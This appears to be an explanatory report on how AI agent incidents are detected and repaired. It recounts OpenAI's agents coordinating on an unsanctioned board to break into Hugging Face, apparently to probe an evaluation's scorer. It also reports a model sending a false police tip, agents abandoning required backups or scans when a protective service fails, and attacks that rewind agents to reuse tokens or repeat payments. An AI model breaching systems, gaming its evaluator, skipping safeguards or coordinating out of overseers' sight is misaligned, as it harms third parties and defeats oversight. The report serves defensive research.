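In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The timeline below draws on two accounts OpenAI published that year, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Path to Astra*.

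| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing who was behind it | Detection, by this date at the latest |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | Attribution and containment |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold | Recovery |
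| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports | Investigation |
| 28 August | OpenAI lets the largest run go ahead | Restart |

A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably behind it. Hugging Face had the logs of the attacked systems and OpenAI had the agents' trajectories, but neither record alone was enough to connect the attack to the agents. A harness with OpenClaw's 24-hour limit on runtime logs could have deleted them before OpenAI knew it needed them. The largest training run stayed on hold for 39 days after the attribution.

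*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Reading the agents' transcripts one at a time would have given investigators a poor picture of this. Removing any single agent would probably have changed nothing, so the useful causes to look for are the ones the agents shared, such as the board and the design of the evaluation.

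METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This affects the remedy, because locking away the answer keys would do little to stop agents that were after the scorer. METR is right to be cautious about motive. Messages the agents wrote during the attack are better evidence than a later confession, but they still may not reflect why the agents acted.

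### Notices that arrive after the logs have gone

Although the October practices are not mainly for victims such as Hugging Face, the agencies tell operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. An operator can only do this after noticing the incident and identifying the victims.

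That can take months. TechRadar's writer, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, gives three examples from the laboratories' 2026 incidents:

- A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.
- Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.

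He argues that such delays can outlast the evidence, because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. By his figures, an Australian agency on that schedule would have had six days left before its logs from the day of the breach were deleted. A company that first learned of the Gemini breach from Google's confirmation would have been about a month too late.

He also objects that the agencies list four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to get into other systems. A victim may have no other trace of the agent, because the trajectory belongs to someone else. The response practices are similarly limited, because they tell a laboratory to revoke the credentials under its own control. If an agent has obtained a token at another company, that company has to find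 and revoke it.

Mitiga would benefit if companies spent more on this kind of monitoring, and the delays come from the writer's own account of what the laboratories disclosed. Still, he sensibly advises any organisation that an agent might reach to keep the audit logs of its accounts and cloud services for longer than 90 days, and to make sure that a laboratory can find the right person to tell about an incident.

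## Undoing what the agent did

What responders can repair depends on the kind of action the agent took, and often on what someone saved beforehand. PocketOS recovered its database because Railway still held a copy, but no copy could have helped if the agent had emailed the company's customer list to a stranger.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the calls an agent makes to its tools.

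| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after copying it | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Taking a payment that the agent can refund | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
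| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Sending a secret to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

A call is R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A call with several effects takes the highest class that applies, and an unclassified tool counts as R4.

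Restoring an earlier state, even perfectly, can erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. Putting back the saved file erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A rule that restores a file only if it hasn't changed since the agent's edit left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

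Version control has the same problem. If a colleague commits work after the agent does, the usual command for undoing the last commit removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's.

Waghmare and Sufi gave provisional labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The review sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable (R1), but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools.

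### Why nobody can take back a disclosure

Even after a message is deleted from a server, the recipient may remember it or have already copied, forwarded or used it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, and don't allow an operator to lower the class while the action remains a disclosure.

A company can change a leaked password so that the stolen copy stops working, but this doesn't reverse anything an intruder did in the meantime. Other leaked information, such as a medical diagnosis, can't be changed. In AIR's example of the copied account list, deleting the copy restores the earlier state only if nobody read it first, and looking at the folder may not reveal whether anyone did.

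A tool that appears only to read can also disclose data. An agent that fetches a web page can put a secret in the address it requests, which reveals the secret to the site's owner. Waghmare and Sufi's gate tracks what has happened in the session. Once the agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

They replayed recorded test runs to see when the gate would have asked for approval. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action, the gate would have paused that action every time. A simpler rule that asks before every write would have paused it in 18. The gate would have paused the other 11 only because it treats web fetches as a possible leak. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused them.

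### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state to which an agent or its environment can return. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace each time the model is about to make a decision. If the agent concludes that it's stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores both the context and the files to that checkpoint, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue. The software copies the earlier part of the run from a log, so the agent doesn't repeat the actions it took before the checkpoint.

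The note matters because a restored agent would otherwise have no memory of its mistake and might make it again.

In one test task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and catalogue a collection that included six deliberately broken files, which it had to leave unchanged. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the broken files with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent started from scratch with notes on its failures, which restored the originals but discarded its finished repairs. It restarted 26 times without completing the task. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, used the right setting and completed the task.

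Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. A run ended when the agent completed the task or failed the same requirement five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, agents that carried on completed 62.2% of tasks, those that restarted with notes completed 78.0%, and those that could rewind completed 87.8%. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%.

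In a stricter comparison, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one twice from identical copies. Agents rescued 30% of the runs when they could rewind and 8% when they couldn't.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers rewound the context but not the files, the agent worked from a record that no longer matched its files, and success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound. Success was 51.2% without the note and 65.9% when the researchers restored only the files.

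*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the note is useful. For the paper, Claude read 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems and judged what could have prevented each failure. It judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it placed the fault in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Nobody checked these particular judgements by hand, so the split is approximate.

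AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It can't undo a network request or a change at an outside service, so it would not have recovered the volume that the PocketOS agent deleted at Railway. In the tests, the agent also received a reliable message whenever its work was wrong, which may not happen in a real incident.

### Compensating in reverse order

When there is no saved state to restore, an agent can sometimes offset an action with a new one, such as refunding a payment. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987 under the name "saga". A saga divides a long job into short steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

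The order of undoing matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then makes a booking under it, it has to cancel the booking before it closes the account.

A developer can write a saga in advance when the steps are fixed, but an agent decides its steps as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the saga from a log of what the agent actually did. Their software, RAC, intercepts every tool call:

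1. Before the tool runs, RAC logs the call and its arguments as pending.
2. It runs the tool. If the call succeeds, RAC saves the result and marks the call as completed.
3. If the tool returns an error, RAC marks the call as failed. It retries errors that look temporary, waiting between attempts, and then has a language model look for another tool that could do the job.
4. If nothing works, RAC uses the log to reconstruct which calls depended on which, and sorts them so that dependent calls come first.
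5. It looks up each call's inverse and the information the inverse needs. For "book flight" this might be "cancel flight", with the confirmation number that the airline returned.
6. It runs the inverses in that order. If one fails, RAC stops and reports the error to the user.

RAC then adds an account of the failure and the repairs to the agent's context, so the agent can decide what to do next without working out the clean-up itself. Because the rollback covers everything in the log, one failed step at the end of a long job can also discard work worth keeping.

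Developers can list the inverses in the agent's settings, and toolmakers can include them in a tool's MCP description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to find them, so the rollback may depend on a model's guess even though fixed code carries it out.

SagaLLM, an earlier system by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, relies more on the language model, which first plans the whole job and writes code for it, including the compensating actions. When something unexpected happens, the model plans again. In one test without limits, the system used five million tokens over ten rounds of planning, then stopped without succeeding.

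Perera and colleagues compared RAC and SagaLLM with an ordinary agent and with one whose prompt explained how to recover. The first test was τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent could succeed by handing the customer to a person. RAC completed 97% to 100% of tasks depending on the subject, about the same as SagaLLM, while the ordinary agent completed 45% to 90%.

They also wrote three scenarios with failures that the task description didn't mention, and ran each scenario three times with each model. Each cell gives the number of successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then with GPT-5.4.

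| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC looks best overall, but only the flight scenario really tests compensation, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC cancelled both in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. With Gemini, RAC ran no compensating actions in either machine scenario. The comparison with SagaLLM is also weakened because Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published code to work and had to rewrite parts of it.

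### Tools with no listed inverse

If RAC can't find an inverse for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of printing text to the screen, which has no inverse command. A system that raised an error whenever it couldn't find an inverse would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

But sending an email has no inverse either, so RAC would skip it as if it were harmless. RAC could then report a complete rollback while the message was still in the customer's inbox, and someone reading that report would have no reason to send a correction.

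Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels suggest how often this might happen. They class 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. If none of these tools had a listed inverse, the assumption would be wrong for 115 of the 448, or about one in four. Those 115 would also be the tools whose effects people most need to know about.

Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest letting the user decide, or asking a language model whether a tool has side effects. A simpler remedy would be for RAC to skip a call only if it has an explicit "no effect" label. RAC could finish the rest of the rollback and list unlabelled calls as unresolved, which would avoid the interruptions that worry its developers.

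### A payment whose reply is lost

Suppose an agent handling an £80 order has to reserve the item, charge the customer's card and email a confirmation. The reservation succeeds. The agent sends the charge, but the connection drops before the payment service's reply arrives, and the harness reports a timeout.

The service may never have received the request, may have declined the card, or may have taken the £80. All three look the same to the agent. If it sends the charge again and the first one went through, the customer pays £160.

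Cancelling the order straight away can also go wrong. The agent might release the item without refunding the £80 charge, because the log lists the charge as failed. The customer would then have paid for nothing. RAC could make this mistake, since its published rollback procedure works from completed actions. Even if RAC tried to refund the charge, it might lack the payment number, which would have been in the lost reply.

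Payment services guard against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the caller attaches to a request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result instead of taking the money twice. RAC retries the logged call, so a key in the arguments would stay the same. However, RAC next tries a different tool, and a second payment company wouldn't recognise the first company's key.

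The agent therefore has to find out what happened before it retries or cancels:

1. The harness marks the charge as unknown and holds the email.
2. It asks the payment service about the order, using the key or order number it sent with the charge.
3. If the service took the money, the harness saves the payment number and the order goes ahead.
4. If the service has no record of the charge, the harness sends the same request with the same key. This is safe even if the first request was only delayed.
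5. If the service can't give an answer, the order waits for a person.

If the shop then decides to cancel, the three steps leave different traces.

| Step | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the item | Release it | Another shopper may have seen "sold out" and left |
| Charge the card | Refund it | Possible fees, a delay, and two entries on the customer's statement |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first message and may have acted on it |

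The refund needs its own key, since the reply to it can also get lost. The email should come last because it's the only step that can't really be undone. If the agent had told the customer after the timeout that the payment had failed, the customer might have paid again with another card.

### When a restored agent pays again

Idempotency keys work because ordinary software resends the same request when it retries. But an agent that returns to a checkpoint writes the request again from scratch and may create a new key.

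*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can lead it to repeat a payment. The agent, Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, made a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected repeated references, and was then restored to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. In all ten trials it paid again under a new reference, and the bank accepted the payment. In ten runs without a restore, it never paid twice. Setting the model to choose its most likely words doesn't fix the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

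Somebody could cause a duplicate payment on purpose. Zheng and colleagues describe a payee, Bob, who also runs the service that confirms receipts. After the agent sends him $500, his service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework automatically restores the agent, which then sends him another $500. The bank's records show two valid payments with different references.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back permission that it has already used. In another scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to a point when it still had the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both trials when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it refused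 every attempt.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log each irreversible call. The log would be kept outside the agent's state so that restoring the agent would not erase it. After a restore, a small language model would compare any new call with the log. If the new call had the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence would return the saved reply without running the new call. If the purpose was different, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work.

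They haven't built it yet, and the comparison could be difficult because two $500 transfers to Bob might be a duplicate or two months' rent. For payments, it would be more dependable for the harness to create one key per order and store it where a restore can't affect it.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five agent frameworks behave when they resume a run, describes a system called Crab that uses saved replies in a similar way. Crab restores the agent's sandbox and supplies the earlier replies so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions. This alone wouldn't solve the problem with the £80 order, because the reply never arrived in that case, so the software has nothing to supply.

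### Keeping only the repairs that help

Because a repair can also do damage, STRATUS, a system for fixing failures in cloud services, treats each attempt as provisional. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, begin by giving the state of the service a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS saves the current state, runs a repair of at most 20 commands and recalculates the score. If the score is the same or lower, STRATUS keeps the repair. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

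In one example, a software upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 while in progress, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, the agent installs a faulty version and the score rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change, returning the score to 15. Because STRATUS judges a repair only at the end, the agent can take a necessary step that temporarily makes things worse. Customers still experience the worse state until the repair finishes or STRATUS undoes it.

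Chen and colleagues prove that the score never ends up higher than it started if only one agent makes changes at a time and the undo works perfectly. To make perfect undo more realistic, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. The developers acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems.

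STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as the other agents tested on two collections of simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. The STRATUS paper credits much of this to the agent being able to try a repair, undo it and try another.

The guarantee covers only harm that the score measures. An agent could empty a customer table without setting off an alert or making a machine unhealthy, and the score would stay the same. In that case the refusal of irreversible commands would have to prevent the loss.

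### Looking for the way back before acting

POLAR applies this caution to every call that changes something. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person list in advance how each tool's effects could be reversed. Before a call runs, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives each step a score:

- An exact inverse gets a score close to 1, reflecting the list-writer's confidence in it.
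- An inverse that works only under a certain condition gets a similar score if the condition currently holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensating action loses part of its score for whatever it can't restore, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, gets 0.

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR refuses the call if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, if the list-writer is fully confident in a refund but counts 10% as lost, the refund scores 0.9 and the payment can go ahead. With a loss of 30%, the refund scores 0.7 and POLAR refuses the payment.

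Kang and colleagues ran six models on the airline, retail and telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, with 150 attempts for each pairing of model and task domain. With POLAR, average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 pairings. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail scores fell for five of the six, and gpt-oss-120B's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model 150 times from returning delivered items and 103 times from exchanging them, although customers legitimately ask for both.

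The airline gains may not come from POLAR's search for a way to undo each change. In a separate test, the researchers allowed only exact inverses. The airline list had none, so POLAR refused almost every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list. An agent that often makes mistakes may do better on these tasks simply by making fewer changes. The study also didn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented or run any of the reversals it had planned.

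Asking a person to approve an action is less drastic than refusing it, but can lead to many requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, their gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have gone through without a request. Saving a copy before certain file edits, so that the edits counted as restorable, eliminated only one of the 1,904 requests.

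## How well language models carry out repairs

RAC runs its compensating actions from fixed code, but an agent under AIR has to turn a written instruction into a repair. How well the agent does this depends partly on how much of the repair someone has written down beforehand.

### AIR without its repair instructions

Xiao and colleagues measured how much the instructions helped by deleting the "remediate" part of every rule. The agent still learned that an incident had occurred and what kind it was, but it had to work out the repair from the recent context, its tools and the state of the environment. The researchers left out the code agent because many of its incidents, such as deleted files, cannot be undone even with instructions.

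| | Repaired with instructions | Repaired without | Time with instructions | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent | 92.3% | 81.0% | 22.2 s | 28.7 s |
| Computer-use agent | 97.7% | 76.6% | 25.9 s | 34.6 s |

The gap for the computer-use agent may be smaller than it looks, because the two repair rates seem to use different denominators. In AIR's main test, this agent caused 47 incidents, detected 44 and repaired 43. The 97.7% rate with instructions matches 43 of 44, which leaves out the three incidents it missed, while the 76.6% rate without instructions matches 36 of 47. If both rates were calculated out of 47, the rate with instructions would be 91.5%, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to 15, or seven repairs.

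The two household rates can't be fractions of the same number of incidents either, because that number would have to be at least 273 and the household test had only 250 tasks. The agents may have caused different numbers of incidents in the two versions of the experiment, or the researchers may have counted them differently.

A cleaner comparison would give every agent the same damage to repair. *SecondChance* (2026) does this with errors that agents made while attempting tasks. It restores the environment to the moment just after the error, so each agent starts from the same state. The researchers first establish whether a fix exists, either by carrying one out or by showing from the environment's code that none is possible, and label the remaining cases as unknown. *UndoBench* (2026) uses 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios to try to separate skill at recovery from skill at the task itself.

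Despite these doubts about the size of the gap, AIR's instructions probably help. But the developers wrote them from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, an advantage that real instructions might lack. An instruction also helps only if the agent can follow it. Some of the rules GPT-5 wrote included the instruction "restore deleted file", which is impossible if nobody kept a copy.

Agents correct many ordinary errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counted 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and found that agents recovered from 659 of them (54.8%) within the same run. In web tasks, they recovered from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%). Half of the desktop recoveries took at most two steps, and half of the web recoveries took at most three. But many of these errors may have left little to repair. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it.

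### Ten compromised servers

Some tests begin after serious damage has been done. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has 50 such scenarios on Ubuntu computers, including exposed personal data, lost files and malicious programs. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models respond to full-scale break-ins.

The researchers set up ten cloud servers, attacked each one over the network and saved a read-only copy of its disk. The model receives this copy, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. It has to reconstruct the attack, report the server's vulnerabilities and insecure settings, and write a repair plan with commands.

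In one of the attacks, the intruder guesses a weak administrator password and installs a program that mines cryptocurrency. The intruder also adds three persistence mechanisms, which can restore the program after somebody removes it: a scheduled job, a system service and a change to a shell start-up file.

The test measures how well a model responds to someone else's attack on these servers, not how well it repairs its own mistakes. An agent repairing its own mistake has the advantage of a trajectory that records what it did, but it may still be relying on the assumption that led to the mistake.

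**Scoring.** Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each covering a specific problem on one of the servers. For each checkpoint, a model can earn up to three detection points for finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause. It can earn up to two planning points for proposing a correct step and completing the repair. Three language models mark the reports, and the final score is the average share of the available points. A planning score of 50% could mean that the model proposed a correct first step for every problem but a complete repair for none.

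A human expert marked ten answers for each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' marks. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.96.

No model fully detected and planned repairs for all the problems on any server. Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but its averages cover only nine servers because it refused to work on one. GPT-5.5 had a much wider gap between the two scores, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning.

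The plans were mostly incomplete rather than wrong. A model would typically advise stopping a malicious program and deleting its file, but it would not advise replacing the stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection or checking that the server's normal services still worked.

Planning has improved in some model families. Claude Opus's score rose from 56.4% to 65.7% over three releases, but Kimi K2.6 scored lower than its predecessor.

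### Problems without an alert

Wang and colleagues designed the attacks so that 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could set off an alert. The rest left only traces such as a changed configuration file. The models generally found the problems the alerts pointed to but rarely searched the whole disk for others.

The average detection score was 75.4% for malicious programs, files and network addresses, which often trigger alerts, and 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which may do nothing noticeable until the server restarts. If a repair plan misses a persistence mechanism, the malware can return after the repair appears to have worked.

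The models still did much better than a conventional scanner that compares the disk with lists of known threats. The scanner scored 43.6% on malicious programs, files and addresses, and 2.1% on persistence mechanisms.

The disk copies were read-only, so the models wrote their plans but never carried them out. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) notes a similar limit in other research, which has shown that repair scripts written by language models are correct but not that they are safe in production.

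Results from running systems are less encouraging. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) had agents look after services in which faults kept appearing. The agents often acted on the right service, but their remedies repaired almost nothing. The faults were operational rather than break-ins, so the results aren't directly comparable with SecRespond's, but they do show that an agent can locate a problem and choose a plausible action without fixing the service.

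### Giving the model a procedure

Wang and colleagues also tested the models with written procedures based on how a security response team works. The procedures describe how experts investigate a threat and organise the fixes, and include templates for reports and repair plans. They contain no file names, vulnerabilities or expected findings from the test servers.

The procedures helped most where planning had been weakest. GPT-5.4's planning score on the cryptocurrency server rose from 26% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.7's scores on persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88% for detection and from 49% to 75% for planning.

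Some of this gain may come from better reporting. A template with a space for stolen passwords prompts the model to mention them, and the markers award points for complete plans. A more complete plan is still useful to whoever carries out the repair, but it doesn't show that the model understands the server better.

A procedure can also narrow a model's search. With a procedure, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. The researchers suspect that the model stopped looking once it had checked the categories in the procedure, although these attacks had left traces elsewhere.

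Written guides work well for diagnosis in more familiar settings. *StepFly* (2025) had agents follow troubleshooting guides for cloud incidents and reports success rates of about 94% with GPT-4.1 and 84% with GPT-4.1-mini. It also presents a tool that gives feedback on the guides, since agents struggle with badly written ones.

An AIR instruction describes the repair for one kind of incident, while SecRespond's procedures describe how to respond to a break-in that nobody has seen before. An agent could use the instruction to deal with the known damage and the procedures as a reminder to look for stolen credentials, other copies and anything that might undo the repair.

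### Losing a protection during a workaround

Other systems can fail while an agent is making a repair. Suppose an agent has to back up a file before correcting it, but the backup service is down. The agent can wait, make a copy another way, or correct the file without a copy.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied this kind of choice by giving agents 12 ordinary tasks that each required some protection, such as keeping a copy of a file before changing it, scanning a file before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. Seven models completed 756 runs. In some runs nothing failed, in others the faults were random, and in the rest the researchers made the protective service fail. They judged the results from the actual files, uploads and queries, not from the agents' reports.

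Agents acted without the required protection in 33.5% of runs even when the researchers caused no faults, and in 49.4% when the researchers targeted the protective service. In 41 of the 249 targeted runs (16.5%), the agent abandoned the protection after the failure, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. Agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that checked only the finished work would have passed those 39.

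DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini worked without them from the start in 25 of 36.

Clearer error messages made little difference in a second experiment, which covered four models and 1,296 runs. Agents abandoned the protection about as often when the tool reported a failure (43 of 143 runs) as when it reported an unknown result (48 of 142). In 68 runs, the agent went ahead even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection wasn't in place.

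### Enforcing the protection outside the agent

Ma and colleagues propose ARGUS, a gate between the agent and its tools. The operator sets conditions on an action's effects, and these apply whichever tool the agent uses. For example, the agent may change a file only if an identical copy already exists. Any tool can make the copy.

ARGUS ties its evidence to each file's current contents, so if the agent edits a file after scanning it, the old scan no longer allows an upload. An agent can also submit a plan with several steps. ARGUS first tries the plan on a simulated copy of the environment, then checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

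The researchers compared three arrangements over 864 runs: no gate, a gate that only blocked unsafe actions, and a gate that also gave the agent instructions for proceeding safely. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs with no gate. A gate should prevent such losses if every sensitive action passes through it, so the number of tasks the agents could still finish is the more useful result.

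| Model, when the protective service failed | Finished safely with blocking only | Finished safely with blocking and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

The benefit for GPT-4o mini is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the matched comparison reaches zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly all its tasks with blocking alone, and guidance helped Qwen Plus only a little.

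The gate also has to check that the agent's authority is still valid. In a scripted test with no language model, the researchers withdrew or changed an authorisation after an action was planned but before it was carried out. A version that relied on the earlier authorisation allowed all 112 actions, while a version that checked again refused all of them. The same problem could arise if a manager approved a repair and then changed their mind.

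### Repairing only what the agent changed

An agent can do damage by "fixing" something that wasn't broken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents respond when falsely accused of a mistake. In one scenario, the agent has made a valid bank transfer, and the test records whether it reverses the payment and sends the money to an unverified account instead. In another, the agent is blamed for a double booking in misleading notes, and the harmful response is to delete a valid reminder and announce a cancellation that nobody wanted.

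A false alarm from a detector could have the same effect. A response system should therefore check what the agent actually changed before repairing anything.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, designed a procedure for this. They call the problem drift, meaning that the agent has departed from its task, perhaps because of a planted instruction or because it stretched a vague goal too far. A separate small model reads the trajectory backwards from the step where an outside detector suspects the drift began:

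1. It decides whether the step fits the user's task.
2. If the step doesn't fit, it lists the changes the step successfully made, leaving out failed attempts.
3. It identifies the applications involved so the software can fetch their documentation.
4. It sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. After several steps in a row that fit the task, it stops going back and decides what to do.

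If the agent only read data, the system restores the agent's message history to a point before the drift. If the text that misled the agent is still there, the system adds a warning. If the agent changed anything, the system sends a person a report and never undoes the changes itself, even when all of them are reversible.

The researchers trained two small models with reinforcement learning and tested the larger, Granite 3.3 2B, on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify. They planted instructions that drew the main agent, GPT-4o, away from its task. When the planted text was gone after the return, goal completion was:

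- 35.3% without any drift
- 0% with drift and no recovery
- 27.5% with the trained small model
- 32.5% with GPT-4o doing the diagnosis

The same small model without training recovered nothing.

These tests involved only reading, so they don't show how well the system handles drift that changes something. In a separate test of the individual steps of the diagnosis, another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Training raised Granite's score from 0.53 to 0.90 for listing the agent's operations, but only from 0.72 to 0.78 for judging whether they could be reversed. That judgement requires knowing which inverse operations each application offers, and the researchers warn that the scoring model might not detect invented ones.

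The backward search also assumes that every step after the drift began is off-task. El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent may drift, return to its task and drift again. The search could then stop at the normal work in between and miss an earlier harmful change. A harness that logged every successful change could avoid this by presenting them all for review.

### Dividing the work

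An operator can use these results to decide what to settle before an incident.

| Part of the repair | Fixed in advance | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the damage | A log of every change and a list of places to check | Tracing what each change affected |
| Choosing a remedy | Tested repairs for known incidents and a list of actions that have an inverse | Proposing a repair for unfamiliar damage |
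| Carrying it out | Required backups, limits on authority and approval rules | Choosing tools and adapting to the current state |
| Finishing | Tests that the repair worked and rules for calling a person | Reporting what remains uncertain |

Fixed repairs can resolve most incidents when the faults are known. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026), a runbook that always applied the standard remedy for each fault resolved 76.1% of incidents. A system that also weighed the risks and could call a person resolved 78.6%, including incidents that the person fixed. A language model that generated repairs without a risk check did worse than the runbook on the study's safety measure (0.214 against 0.183, where lower is better).

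The model needs more freedom when the damage is unfamiliar, but it can propose a repair without having the authority to carry it out. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that the surrounding system decide which of the agent's proposals to permit and when. Similarly, in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* by Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), an agent's request for a rollback to a checkpoint only starts a review by another model.

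For AIR's copied-file incident, a developer could define the quarantine step in advance, along with a rule to call a person if the file contains a password. The agent would search for other copies and work out who could have read them. Ordinary software would then confirm that the exposed copies were gone and the original was intact.

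## Turning an incident into a new guardrail

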